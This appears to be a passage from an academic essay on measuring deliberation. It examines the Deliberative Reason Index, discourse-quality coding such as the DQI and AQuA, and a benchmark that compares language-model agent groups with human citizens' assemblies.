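If all the members arrive with the same considerations and preferences, they have little to integrate. Landemore (2012), in *Why the Many Are Smarter than the Few and Why It Matters*, argues that the quality of democratic decisions depends more on participants' cognitive diversity than on their individual ability. *Democracy Isn't That Smart (But We Can Make It Smarter)* (2016), a critique of her book on the subject, explains cognitive diversity as differences in how people solve problems, and traces much of her case to studies by Lu Hong and Scott Page.

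Suppose five engineers are looking for a way to keep a weak bridge in use. They all think of strengthening the deck, and they all give up when they see the price. A bus driver then suggests letting traffic across in one direction at a time, which would halve the load, and the engineers can work out the details. She knows less about bridges than any of them, but she can carry on from the point where they all got stuck, and where a sixth engineer would probably have got stuck too. In *Deliberation, cognitive diversity, and democratic inclusiveness* (2013), Landemore concludes that larger assemblies are smarter, other things being equal and on some reasonable assumptions, and she uses this to argue for choosing representatives at random.

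Hong and Page's Diversity Trumps Ability Theorem makes demanding assumptions, including that nobody in the pool of problem-solvers can always find the best option alone, but that for every worse option somebody can find an improvement. *Cognitive Diversity, Binary Decisions, and Epistemic Democracy* points out that a choice between two options can never satisfy the theorem's assumptions. If closing the bridge is right and keeping it open is wrong, anyone who can improve on the wrong answer can find the right one alone. Benson (2021), in *The epistemic value of deliberative democracy*, objects to an "oracle assumption", roughly that the members will recognise the best solution once somebody proposes it. In politics they may well not, because the consequences are hard to foresee and people with different values may not agree on what makes a solution best.

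These objections weaken the theorem as an argument for democracy, but diversity is desirable for a simpler reason. A group can only integrate considerations that somebody raises, and people tend to raise what their own lives have taught them. Flechtner relies on Landemore for the stronger claim that deliberation's epistemic value comes partly from diversity. He warns against mistaking convergence among people who were already alike for the integration of different views.

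### How the Deliberative Reason Index works

Niemeyer and colleagues measure deliberative reason with the Deliberative Reason Index (DRI). They give each participant a survey before the forum and again after it. One of their cases concerned the Bloomfield Track, a rough road through the Daintree rainforest in Australia. The survey has two parts:

1. The participants place about 20 to 40 statements on a scale from "most agree" to "most disagree". One statement was that erosion from the track permanently damages the coral reefs below it, and another was that everyone in Queensland is better off for having such a road.
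2. They rank a small number of options, usually fewer than ten. In this case there were five, from paving the track to closing it and restoring the land.

The researchers then take every possible pair of participants and compute two correlations, one for how similarly the pair answered the first part and one for how similarly they ranked the options. Flechtner specifies Spearman correlations, which compare orderings. Two people who put everything in the same order have a correlation of 1, and two people with exactly opposite orders have −1. Unrelated orders give about 0. The gap between a pair's two correlations measures how badly their agreement on preferences matches their agreement on considerations. For a group of $n$ people, with $n_p = n(n-1)/2$ pairs, Flechtner gives the formula

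$$\text{DRI} = 1 - \frac{2}{n_p}\sum_{(i,j)} \big|\rho_s(C_i, C_j) - \rho_s(P_i, P_j)\big|,$$

where $C_i$ stands for person $i$'s ratings of the considerations, $P_i$ for her ranking of the options and $\rho_s$ for the Spearman correlation. In other words, the index is 1 minus twice the average gap. An average gap of 0.5 gives a score of 0.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe fill in such a survey about a bridge.

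| Pair | Correlation on considerations | Correlation on preferences | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Ana and Chloe | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Ben and Chloe | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The gaps add up to 0.8, so

$$\text{DRI} = 1 - \tfrac{2}{3}(0.8) \approx 0.47.$$

Ana and Chloe see the issue in much the same way but want quite different things. Perhaps Chloe had assumed that a weight limit would keep ambulances off the bridge. If a discussion corrects that assumption and the gap between her and Ana falls to 0.2, while the other gaps stay the same, the total falls to 0.4 and the index rises to 0.73. The three may still disagree about the bridge, but the index rises because their disagreement now corresponds better to their differences over the considerations.

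If Ana, Ben and Chloe had given identical answers from the start, every correlation would be 1, every gap would be 0 and the group would score a perfect 1 before any discussion. Its score could not rise afterwards, however well they talked. A group can also get a perfect score when its members disagree. Suppose the members of two parties copy all their ratings and rankings from their party's leaflet, and the two leaflets are exact opposites. For two members of the same party, the correlations for ratings and rankings are both 1. For two members of different parties, they are both −1. Every gap is again 0, although nobody has weighed anything.

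Flechtner therefore adds a separate measure of diversity. He treats each person's standardised answers as a point $x_i$ in a space with one dimension for every item in the survey, and averages the straight-line distance between people:

$$D = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j} \lVert x_i - x_j \rVert_2 .$$

This measure would detect identical respondents, whose $D$ is 0, but not the two parties, who are far apart. It is also narrower than what Landemore has in mind, because two people can approach a problem differently and still give the same answers.

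Kreia Umbelino and Veri (2026) describe another check in *deliberr*, the manual for a software package that computes the index. The check compares the observed score with scores from thousands of random rearrangements of the data, to test whether the links between considerations and preferences could be due to chance. If the software shuffles the rankings among participants, identical respondents would fail the test, because every rearrangement would also score 1. The two parties would pass, because shuffling would separate many members' rankings from their ratings.

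Flechtner's formula also has a small flaw. He says that the index lies between −1 and 1, but two people with a correlation of 1 on considerations and −1 on preferences have a gap of 2, which gives

$$1 - 2 \times 2 = -3.$$

Larger groups cannot reach this extreme, because three people cannot all hold rankings opposite to one another's. But five people who agree on every consideration and split three to two over opposite rankings still score −1.4. Niemeyer and colleagues describe the calculation in words and leave the details to a supplement. They plot each pair's two correlations against each other and measure the distance from the line where the two are equal. This distance is the gap divided by $\sqrt{2}$, so the approach is the same. They say that scores mostly fall between 0 and 1 in practice, and the lowest in their table is −0.07, so the mistake about the range makes little difference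 to their results. A bigger practical problem is that Kreia Umbelino and Veri's software has an "original" and an "adjusted" formula and uses the adjusted one by default. The manual doesn't explain the adjustment, and anyone comparing scores from different studies has to find out which formula each one used.

### What happened in 19 human forums

Niemeyer and colleagues applied the index to 19 forums, all in Western countries. The participants were ordinary residents in 17 forums and stakeholders, people with a particular interest in the issue, in the other two. The score rose in 16 forums and fell in three. Eleven of the rises were statistically significant at the 5% level. Taking part was associated with an average increase of about 0.11 in a participant's own score, which combines all the pairs she forms with other group members.

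| Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Bloomfield Track | −0.07 | 0.49 |
| Fremantle bridge | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| Uppsala, briefing on how to deliberate | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| Uppsala, group building and mental training | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| Uppsala, no deliberation | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Genome editing, Australia | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| Genome editing, no deliberation | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Australian Citizens' Parliament | 0.14 | 0.02 |

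The Bloomfield Track group made the largest gain, though it had only 12 members. At the start, they agreed on many of the considerations but were split over the road. Niemeyer and colleagues attribute this split to misleading claims by both environmental and development interests. After the forum, the members' preferences matched the considerations they had largely agreed on from the start. Niemeyer and Veri (2022), in *Deliberative Reason Index*, add that a few members still wanted more evidence before endorsing the road's closure, and that the group could accept this as a reasonable position.

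The two groups that did not deliberate help show whether people answer more consistently just because they have taken the survey before. Neither group's score changed significantly, but two groups are few to compare with 19 forums. Also, only 387 of the 722 participants completed the necessary surveys, and they may have been more engaged than the rest.

Group building made the biggest difference. Niemeyer and colleagues rate it on a five-point scale. At the lower levels, participants only introduce themselves or hear a briefing on how to deliberate. At the fourth level they work out their own rules for the discussion, and at the fifth they also receive mental training such as mindfulness exercises. In the 11 forums at the top two levels, the index rose by 0.20 on average, compared with 0.06 in the other eight. Scores tended to be lower on complex issues when there had been little group building,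 but not at the upper end of the scale. The Uppsala study, on the city's begging policy, compared two levels directly and also found a larger gain with more group building. In the other forums, organisers who spent time on group building may also have run the forums better in other ways.

Given these results, talking may be less important than the conditions under which people talk. A seminar notice from the Australian National University lists "the primacy of deliberative exchange" among the assumptions that Niemeyer's findings challenge. Members of the three forums whose scores fell had met, heard information and discussed the issue, so it is hard to treat a rise in the index as necessary for deliberation unless we conclude that they failed to deliberate.

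The index might also rise because people conform to the majority rather than reason together. Niemeyer and colleagues reply that if people conformed only in their preferences, those would converge while their considerations stayed apart, so the gaps would widen and the index would fall. If they conformed on both, the index would rise. But in the plots, pairs who still disagreed on both considerations and preferences also moved closer to the line of perfect consistency, which conformity would not produce. Participants also filled in the surveys privately, which gave them less reason to pretend.

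Experts might also have supplied a framework that everyone adopted. Niemeyer and colleagues found no sign of this in further analyses, and they think it unlikely where advocates of different sides address the group. They are more cautious about plain information, because it can raise the index somewhat and its effect is hard to separate from that of discussion. Flechtner describes the index as robust to information provision, which is a stronger claim than Niemeyer and colleagues make.

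### Criticisms of the index

Scores depend heavily on who writes the survey. Niemeyer and Veri acknowledge that bland statements can produce a high score before anyone has deliberated, because people easily find common ground on them. A survey that leaves out a crucial consideration can make a group look less reasonable than it is. Scores from different surveys are also not directly comparable, although statistical models can partly correct for this. Researchers traditionally find good statements by conducting long interviews and reading widely in the media. In a 2025 thesis, Flechtner describes this work as laborious and unstandardised, and proposes having a language model draft the statements from a large collection of news articles. That would cover more of the public debate, but it could underrepresent the views of people journalists quote less often.

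The problem may affect one of Niemeyer and Veri's own findings. They report that 43 climate sceptics scored 0.39 as a group, while 59 non-sceptics scored 0.59 on the same survey. They conclude that the sceptics showed less deliberative reason, and cite other research linking scepticism with motivated reasoning, the habit of looking for reasons to believe what one wants to believe. They may be right, but the sceptics would also score lower if the survey had missed some of the considerations that mattered most to them.

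The index also scores each person by her fit with the others. Suppose everyone on the council agrees about the value of safety and the cost of repairs, and everyone except one engineer wants to close the bridge. She knows that the cracks are harmless, but no statement in the survey mentions them. When she is paired with any other member, the two agree closely on considerations but not on preferences, so she gets the lowest individual score even though only she has understood the problem. This follows from defining deliberative reason as a property of a group. The index would rise if she explained the cracks and the others changed their minds, but it would also rise if she gave in.

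Other critics of deliberative theory question the emphasis on argument itself. According to Flechtner's thesis, Iris Marion Young and Lynn Sanders wanted deliberation to include storytelling and rhetoric, so that people with different backgrounds and ways of speaking could take part. The DRI doesn't measure how people speak. If a resident told the council how her husband nearly died in an ambulance on the long detour, the survey would record only the changes in people's ratings and rankings. Niemeyer and colleagues have a partial reply, because they deliberately ask about "considerations" and not just reasons, and they include values and experience, such as what it is like to live with a disability. A story can therefore affect the score if the survey includes a statement to which it is relevant. But the index can't show whether the others listened to the resident or dismissed her and changed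 their minds for another reason. Mary Scudder, who writes about measuring listening in the same volume as Niemeyer and Veri, warns against equating listening with its outcomes. She was not discussing the DRI, but her warning also applies to a rise in the index, which is an outcome.

Chantal Mouffe sees conflict as central to democracy and objects to the aim of resolving it. Meta-consensus answers part of this objection, because it allows people to go on disagreeing. But it still requires them to share a framework, and some conflicts are about the framework itself. For example, a resident who thinks the council has no right to decide about the bridge will not express that view by ranking the five options.

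The index doesn't measure power either. Niemeyer and colleagues argue that subtle domination, for example by a forceful personality or a higher social class, would lower the score for the same reason as conformity. This holds if the weaker members give way on the options but keep their own view of the issue. If they also adopt the dominant member's considerations, the gaps close and the score rises. Power can also affect who stays in the group. In one of the climate forums, the firmest sceptics left once they realised that their views would not prevail, and the group's deliberative reason improved afterwards.

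## What fluent, well-mannered argument is evidence of

Surveying a group's members before and after they talk takes a lot of work, and researchers often have only a transcript. Many therefore score the discussion itself, for instance on how well people justify their proposals and how respectfully they answer one another. A resident who finds the model's reply about the bridge balanced and polite is informally making the same kind of judgement. How strongly such a reply suggests that the model weighed the considerations depends on what else could have produced it.

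### How researchers score a discussion

A widely used measure is the Discourse Quality Index (DQI). Steenbergen, Bächtiger and colleagues (2003), in *Measuring Political Deliberation*, based it on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's account of fair argument. A coder goes through a debate speech by speech and picks out the speeches that contain a demand, meaning a proposal about what should or should not happen. Each of these gets a code in seven categories:

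- **Participation:** whether the speaker could take part without disruptive interruptions (0 or 1).
- **Level of justification:** from no reason at all (0) to at least two complete justifications (3).
- **Content of justification:** whether the speaker appeals to the interests of particular groups, to the common good or to both.
- **Respect for groups:** how the speaker talks about the people the policy is meant to help (0 to 2).
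- **Respect for demands:** how the speaker treats other people's proposals (0 to 2).
- **Respect for counterarguments:** from ignoring them (0) to explicitly valuing them (3).
- **Constructive politics:** from sticking to a position (0) to offering a compromise on the matter under debate (2).

A justification is complete if it links the proposal to the result. "We should close the bridge for the sake of safety" would get a 1 for level of justification. "We should close the bridge because the cracked deck could give way under a lorry" would get a 2.

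Steenbergen and a colleague tried the index on a 1998 debate in the British House of Commons about policies for women. They coded 56 speeches separately and agreed on 461 of 504 judgements, or 91.5%. This slightly overstates their agreement, because three of the nine items they judged had the same result for every speech. Without those three items, they agreed on 293 of 336 judgements, or 87%. They agreed on the level of justification 73% of the time.

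In that debate, an opposition member raised a concern about the equal funding of men's and women's pensions. The minister, Harriet Harman, replied that the member "raises an important issue" and that the pensions review was discussing it with actuaries. The coders gave this reply the top code for respect for counterarguments. Harman may have thought hard about the point, but a minister who had already dismissed it could have said the same. No speaker offered a compromise, so all 56 speeches got the lowest code for constructive politics.

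Steenbergen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Habermas also requires speakers to be sincere, but the index leaves sincerity out because nobody can directly observe a speaker's true preferences. It doesn't cover the substance of the arguments either. They call respect for counterarguments a necessary condition for weighing alternatives, which doesn't imply that respectful speakers have weighed them.

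Coding by hand is slow, so Behrendt, Wagner and colleagues (2024), in *AQuA*, automated a similar kind of scoring. Flechtner describes AQuA as an automated DQI, but its 20 criteria come mainly from a coding scheme for German online comments and include insults, sarcasm and the use of capital letters to imply shouting. For each criterion, Behrendt and colleagues trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights that plugs into an existing language model. The adapter predicts the code from 0 to 3 that a trained human coder would give. The score for a comment $x$ is

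$$s(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{20} w_k f_k(x),$$

where $f_k(x)$ is the predicted code for criterion $k$ and $w_k$ is the weight of that criterion. A final step rescales the result to run from 0 to 5.

The weights depend on what readers like. Groups of nine crowd workers judged whether each of 1,742 comments enriched the discussion. Each criterion's weight is the correlation between their majority verdicts and the trained coders' codes for that criterion.

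| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Proposes a solution | 0.395 |
| Justifies a statement | 0.290 |
| Refers to other users' personal characteristics | 0.211 |
| Is relevant to the topic | 0.209 |
| Expresses respect or thanks | 0.007 |
| Refers to the content of other comments | −0.028 |
| Asks a genuine question | −0.073 |
| Uses sarcasm | −0.152 |

The weight for personal characteristics is surprising, but it is based on only one comment with such a remark, out of the 178 coded on this criterion.

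In AQuA, full marks for proposing a solution would add 0.89 points to the final score of the model's replies about the bridge, and full marks for justification would add 0.65. Full marks for respect would add 0.02, and taking up the resident's argument would subtract 0.06. The concession about ambulances would by itself add almost nothing. AQuA also scores each contribution separately, so it cannot show whether the model changed its recommendation because of what the resident wrote.

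Behrendt and colleagues checked AQuA against two other collections. The first contained 1,121 English news comments that annotators had labelled as constructive or not. The researchers machine-translated the comments into German, and AQuA's scores predicted the labels with an F1 of 81.7 out of 100. (F1 combines the share of comments flagged as constructive that are constructive with the share of constructive comments that are flagged.) However, the researchers chose the cut-off score that worked best on these same comments, so AQuA would probably do somewhat worse on new ones.

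The second collection came from Europolis, a 2009 forum in which citizens from across Europe discussed topics including migration. Behrendt and colleagues read the three highest-scoring and three lowest-scoring contributions. The top three argued for a view at some length, and the bottom three were questions. In one, the speaker admitted not knowing what the group was discussing and asked whether it was about quotas. That question may have helped the group more than another speech would have. The checks support AQuA as a measure of what people consider a good comment. The checks did not test whether the commenters had weighed anything, and Behrendt and colleagues do not claim otherwise.

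### From good argument to weighing

People who take a model's fluent argument as a sign of deliberation seem to reason roughly as follows:

1. In people, well-justified, respectful and responsive argument usually comes from weighing reasons.
2. The model produces such argument.
3. Such argument usually has the same source in models as in people.
4. So the model has probably weighed the reasons.

Models clearly produce fluent, well-mannered argument. In Flechtner's experiments, they scored about as high on AQuA as the Europolis participants did. The other two premises are more doubtful.

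Flechtner cites research on human forums to show that a respectful, well-run discussion can fail to improve anybody's understanding. One of his sources, *Small Differences that Matter* (Baccaro, Bächtiger and Deville, 2014), reports an experiment from March 2012 in which 122 students in Geneva discussed whether foreigners who had lived there legally for at least eight years should be able to vote and stand for election. The researchers randomly assigned the students to one of three formats, with four groups in each. In one format, the moderator asked everyone to take a position at the start and justify it. In another, he asked them only to introduce themselves and not to take a position yet. In the third, the groups began with the relevant values and facts, and took positions after about 40 minutes.

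| | Position at the start | No position at the start | Reflection first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributions raising a relevant factor | 91% | 81% | 81% |
| Empty contributions | 7% | 16% | 15% |
| Average change of opinion, on a scale from 0 to 10 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Significant gain in factual knowledge | Yes | No | Yes |

The students who did not take a position at the start changed their opinions most, but they learnt nothing measurable. For each extra point of initial support among the rest of the group, a student's own opinion moved about 1.1 points further in favour. This effect was smaller in the other two formats and not statistically significant. Baccaro and colleagues suspect that pressure to conform played a part. So a change of mind, which seems a good sign in the bridge example, went with weaker argument and more group influence in this study.

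The study weakens the first premise less than Flechtner's use of it suggests. The students who took a position at the start argued best on these measures, and they also learnt. Those who reflected first learnt about as much, but their contributions scored little better than those of the students who learnt nothing. Good argument and learning were therefore only weakly linked, at least in these twelve groups of students.

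The best arguments also came from the students who changed their minds least. They may have had good reasons to keep their opinions. But Baccaro and colleagues think that asking students to state their opinions early may have led them to rationalise those opinions. If so, some students spent the evening finding arguments for a conclusion they had already reached, as the clerk who wanted a quiet street did in his memo to the council.

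In *“Benchmarking” Deliberative Quality across Sites*, Bächtiger and Lindell compare DQI codes from parliaments and other settings. About 39% of parliamentary speeches in four countries contained sophisticated or in-depth justifications, compared with 10% of citizens' contributions to Europolis. Members of parliament probably don't weigh reasons four times as often as other citizens. They have more time and resources to prepare, and as Bächtiger and Lindell point out, the purpose of public parliamentary debate could be seen as robust argument rather than reflection. The citizens were more polite, showing open disrespect in 4% of contributions, compared with 24% in the parliaments.

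These figures also give the premise some support. Independent coders had identified four Swiss committee sessions as close to ideal deliberation, and 68% of the speeches there contained sophisticated or in-depth justifications. Among people, then, good argument is a sign of weighing, but there are many exceptions, such as ministers who defend agreed policies and barristers who argue for whichever side hires them. Bächtiger and Lindell add that nobody has established how high a DQI score must be for a discussion to count as good deliberation.

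### Why the inference is weaker for models

When a person argues well, that is evidence that they weighed the issue, largely because it is hard to argue well without thinking. Someone who has never thought about the bridge will probably not mention the shops on the far bank, and will struggle to answer an objection about ambulances. Language models get a lot of practice at this kind of writing in training, so a model would probably write balanced, courteous replies whether or not it weighed anything. In principle, even a machine that looked up stored replies could produce them.

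This objection applies more strongly to some conditions for deliberating than to others. A reply that mentions the repair bill, the detour and the hospital in the right places is fairly good evidence that something in the model represents these considerations, but much weaker evidence that they determined the recommendation.

Monti (2026), in *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*, gives a different reason to doubt that fluent speech has the same source in models as in people. He starts by distinguishing performance, what a speaker produces, from competence, the underlying ability. For Habermas, a competent speaker claims that what she says is true, that it is appropriate among the people she is addressing, and that she means it. Monti argues that these claims depend on the speaker's relations to the natural world, to other people and to her own inner life. He thinks chatbots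 lack all three relations, so they perform communication without being fully competent at it. The DQI comes from the same theory but leaves out sincerity, so a chatbot could get top codes in every category and still lack something Habermas considers essential.

Monti's argument less clearly rules out weighing. His conclusion is about taking part in discourse as an equal, and a system might weigh a detour against the risk of collapse without being an equal participant. He also assumes that models have no inner states that could make a claim sincere. His remark that a model extrapolates from responses in its training data comes close to the redescription fallacy. His argument does show that very different kinds of speaker can score highly for discourse.

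Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose that before reading the reply, you think there is a 0.20 probability that the model weighs reasons. A model that does so would produce fluent, balanced argument with probability 0.95, and one that does not would produce it with probability 0.90. The odds of weighing start at 0.20 to 0.80, or 0.25, and the reply changes them to

$$0.25 \times \frac{0.95}{0.90} \approx 0.264,$$

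which is a probability of about 0.21. Now suppose that you start with the same 0.20 for a person you know little about, but that people who have not weighed the reasons argue this well only 30% of the time. The odds rise to

$$0.25 \times \frac{0.95}{0.30} \approx 0.792,$$

or a probability of about 0.44.

| | Probability of weighing before | After fluent argument | After no fluent argument |
|---|---|---|---|
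| Model | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| Person | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.02 |

With these numbers, a fluent reply is weak evidence that the model weighs reasons. A failure to produce one would be stronger evidence, cutting the probability that the model weighs reasons almost in half, because a model that doesn't weigh them would be twice as likely to fail (0.10 compared with 0.05). This only holds if the model had a fair chance to argue. If the user asked for a one-word answer, the lack of argument would mean very little.

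If training has made a model fluent on almost every topic, then once you know this, another fluent reply is practically no evidence of weighing, because you would expect it whether or not the model weighs anything. Multiplying the odds by 0.95/0.90 for each of a hundred replies would raise the probability of weighing from 0.20 to 0.98, but this treats the replies as independent evidence, like the testimony of a hundred witnesses who have never met. Counting replies this way may be one reason people who use chatbots every day become more confident than the evidence warrants.

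The strength of this evidence depends on the assumed 0.90 chance that a model that doesn't weigh reasons would still argue fluently, which nobody has measured. If the chance were 0.60, the same reply would raise the probability that the model weighs reasons from 0.20 to 0.28. Anyone who thinks fluency is strong evidence therefore needs to explain why a model trained on human argument would often fail to argue fluently without weighing reasons.

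### Approval by readers

Perhaps people can recognise weighing from its results, even if a coding scheme can't detect it. The best-known system whose success depends on readers' approval is probably the Habermas Machine, which Tessler and colleagues presented in 2024. As Flechtner describes it, a language model writes a statement meant to express a group's common ground. The participants rate the statement, and the model revises it towards wording that the group can accept. Participants preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators.

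Flechtner accepts this result but argues that it leaves open how the participants reached common ground. They may have considered one another's reasons and changed their views, or the model may have found wording that suited the views they already had. Suppose five residents disagree about the bridge and the system offers the statement "The town should keep people safe without cutting anyone off from essential services." All five might rate it highly. The resident who wants the bridge closed sees a commitment to safety, and the one who wants it open sees a promise of access to the hospital. Their ratings would look the same if they had spent a month working out a shared position.

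Flechtner thinks that deliberation succeeds through its effect on people's understanding, and a preference for one statement over another does not measure that effect. His objection is compatible with the machine doing part of a mediator's job well. A human mediator also looks for wording that opponents can accept, and she need not form a view about the bridge to do so. If participants prefer the machine's statements to hers, it may well be better at that part of her job.

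He suggests using the DRI to tell the two explanations apart, since it should rise if the residents now share a framework. A simpler check would be to ask each resident separately what the statement implies for an ambulance at three in the morning. If people who all approve of the statement give incompatible answers, they agree on little more than its wording.

Flechtner's other argument against the system is weaker. He cites a study in which language models struggled to rank policy options in a way that reflected an integrated view of the considerations, and he doubts that such models can predict how people with different values will rank statements. But a model that lacks an integrated view of its own may still be good at predicting other people's preferences. If participants did prefer the system's statements, it had some success in finding what they would like.

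That success is also evidence about the model, because pleasing people who disagree usually requires some sensitivity to what each of them objects to. It doesn't require bringing their reasons together, since vague wording can avoid an objection without answering it. The revision process also weakens approval as evidence, much as training weakens fluency as evidence. If a system keeps changing a text until people like it, they will probably like the final version whether or not any weighing went into it.

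### Approval by other models

Researchers increasingly use one language model to judge another's output, because this is cheap and the judges often agree. Flechtner reports that Song, Zheng and Xu (2026) found a "shared illusion" in such agreement, in which the judges converged on surface features and missed the output's substantive quality.

Agreement between judges shows that they are applying similar standards, but those standards may be wrong. Two thermometers from the same faulty batch can give the same reading and both be five degrees too high. Likewise, the 91.5% agreement between the human coders of the House of Commons debate shows that two people can apply the DQI consistently, but not that the speeches with high codes came from careful weighing.

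When one model judges another's argument, the two have often learnt from similar text and similar human preferences. If training has taught one to write "on the other hand" and the other to reward it, a high mark may reflect only their similar training. More judges with similar training would add little further evidence.

A researcher could test for this by giving the judges an altered version of the bridge reply that keeps the headings, polite concessions and balanced structure but gives reasons that have no bearing on the recommendation. For instance, it might argue for keeping a lane open because the bridge has attractive lamps. If the judges gave both versions the same mark for weighing the considerations, they would be responding to the form. If they gave the altered version a lower mark, they would have noticed whether the reasons support the conclusion. Even that result would not show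 that those reasons led the writer to the conclusion.

Readers can make a similar mistake about facts. Loru and colleagues (2025) use the word "epistemia" for the illusion of knowledge that arises when plausibility replaces verification, and Flechtner sees a parallel risk in judging deliberation. If the model writes that the detour adds twelve minutes to an ambulance journey, the figure sounds reasonable, and a busy councillor may repeat it without checking. She could check it by timing the drive, but even if the figure were exactly right, she would still not know whether it had affected the model's recommendation.

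## A test of necessary conditions, and what language models scored

Fluent argument is weak evidence of weighing considerations, so Flechtner combines it with two other measures. He scores groups of models on how well they argue, whether discussion brings their preferences into line with their considerations, and how much their views differ at the start. He argues that all three are necessary for deliberation, so nobody can claim that a group deliberates if it fails on any of them. Passing all three does not establish that a group deliberates.

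### How the benchmark works

Flechtner ran the experiments in DelibSim, the simulation environment that *Can LLMs deliberate?* presents. Each run involved five agents (model instances with their own instructions) and one of 12 topics from real citizens' assemblies, such as Swiss healthcare reform or the Fremantle bridge. The agents first completed the survey for the Deliberative Reason Index (DRI), rating the considerations and ranking the options. They then discussed the topic for two rounds, speaking in random order and receiving the full transcript so far, and completed the survey again.

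The experiment had three conditions. In the survey-only condition, the agents took the survey twice without discussion, which shows how much their answers vary anyway. In the second condition, a basic prompt told them they were taking part in a citizens' assembly and should deliberate. In the third, a normative prompt added that they should give reasons, engage with other perspectives, aim for the common good and avoid premature consensus.

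The models came from five families: GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2. Flechtner used versions with and without extended reasoning where both were available, and added two mixed line-ups whose agents came from different families. This made 11 configurations, and he repeated every combination five times:

$$11 \times 12 \times 3 \times 5 = 1{,}980 \text{ runs.}$$

A third of these, 660 runs, were survey-only, with no discussion. He took his human comparisons for the quality of argument from Europolis, using 910 contributions or speakers (he doesn't specify which), and for everything else from 407 participants in the 12 assemblies.

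### What the groups scored

| | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of argument (AQuA) | 2.94 | 2.98 |
| Gain in DRI, normative prompt | 0.029 | 0.099 |
| 95% interval for the gain | −0.004 to 0.076 | 0.026 to 0.196 |
| Diversity before discussion | 6.5 | 18.8 |
| Change in diversity | +0.26 (normative), +0.37 (basic) | −1.21 |

The models scored about as well as people on AQuA, the automated score of discussion quality. The difference was very small, about a tenth of the standard deviation of the human scores. It also narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.052), though that alone would not show that the two are equal. The models' scores varied much less, with a standard deviation of about 0.12 compared with 0.43 for people.

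The gain in DRI is harder to interpret. Under the normative prompt, its p-value is 0.005, or 0.015 after correction for multiple comparisons, yet its 95% interval includes zero. Flechtner calculated the p-value by shuffling the results within each topic, which tests whether the prompt made a difference on these 12 topics. He calculated the interval by resampling the topics, which shows how much the average might change with a different set. So discussion probably helped a little on these topics, but it might not help on others. Under the basic prompt, the interval runs from −0.011 to 0.057 and the corrected p-value is 0.158, so there may have been no gain.

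Flechtner says the models gained about 30% as much as people. That figure is rough because the interval for people's gain starts at 0.026, just below the models' average gain.

The models gained most on the Fremantle bridge, about 0.24, but their scores fell on Swiss healthcare and on begging in Uppsala. People in the forums that Niemeyer and colleagues studied gained 0.13 on the bridge, so the models may have done better than people there, although the two studies may have used different versions of the formula. Both Uppsala groups that deliberated also gained. Flechtner concludes that discussion between models works on practical questions but fails on contested ones, where people need it most.

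This is plausible, but the topics don't divide so neatly. In one viewpoint that Flechtner drew from the Fremantle participants, any replacement of the old timber bridge is "an act of cultural erasure", which is not a practical objection. No effect on a single topic remains significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and he describes these patterns as suggestive.

### How similar the models were to one another

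The models and people differed most clearly in diversity, the average distance between two participants' survey answers. The models' diversity started at about a third of the human figure, and their answers moved slightly further apart during discussion, while people's moved closer together. In the transcripts, the agents seldom defended incompatible positions. When they seemed to differ, they were usually elaborating on different parts of a shared position.

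Part of this similarity comes from the set-up. Flechtner ran the models at temperature zero, which makes the program choose the most probable token every time, so five copies of one model given the same survey should give almost the same answers. Groups that begin so close together also have little room to converge. The rise of 0.26 is only 4% of their starting diversity, and calling it a reversal of the human pattern seems an overstatement.

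The mixed line-ups are better evidence because their members were different models. They started at about 9.5, still only half the human figure.

The units are also puzzling. Standardising answers normally means rescaling each item so that its standard deviation is 1. For a survey with $d$ items, the average squared distance between two people is then about $2d$, so the average distance can't be much more than

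$$\sqrt{2d} = \sqrt{2 \times 50} = 10$$

for a survey with 50 items, which is about as long as these surveys get. A human average of 18.8 must therefore rest on some other scale, perhaps one that pools the answers of people and models. A different scale might change the ratio of one third.

It probably wouldn't change the general finding, because another team found the same lack of variety in a simpler way. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, gave a recent model, GPT-6-sol, the profiles of 640 fictional Koreans and asked for each one's first and second choices on policy questions from national surveys. The model gave identical choices for two profiles of the same sex, education, age group and region 46 to 47% of the time. Two real people who matched in these ways made identical choices only 4 to 8% of the time.

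### Giving the agents different viewpoints

The agents may have been so similar only because they all had the same instructions. To test this, Flechtner ran a pilot of 60 discussions, on three topics and with two models, in which every agent in a group received a different viewpoint. He sorted the human participants into five clusters by how they had rated the considerations before their assembly, and each group had one agent per cluster. A language model wrote a short description of each cluster's viewpoint, based on the five considerations that most set it apart. A description passed if a second model correctly identified at least three of those considerations from it.

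| | Models with assigned viewpoints | People |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity before discussion | 27.7 | 18.8 |
| Change in DRI | −0.058 (p = 0.456) | 0.099 |
| Change in agreement on considerations | 0.066 (p = 0.039) | 0.077 |
| Change in agreement on preferences | −0.008 (not significant) | 0.104 |

The viewpoints made the groups more diverse than the human assemblies, but the DRI did not rise. The high diversity may be partly due to the clusters being very uneven in size. On energy policy, one cluster contained 14 of the 29 participants and another only one, yet each cluster had one of the five seats. Unusual views therefore had far more weight than in the assembly.

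Flechtner emphasises the last two rows of the table. People's preferences converged more than their considerations did, as if they were working out what followed from the considerations they shared. The models' considerations converged but their preferences did not. He infers that models tend to adjust their considerations to fit their preferences, which would be rationalisation, as when the clerk wrote a memo in favour of the quiet street he already wanted.

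The figures give weaker support than he suggests for his claim that models change on the dimension that people hold stable. People's agreement on considerations rose by 0.077, slightly more than the models' did. The difference between them is that the models' preferences didn't change.

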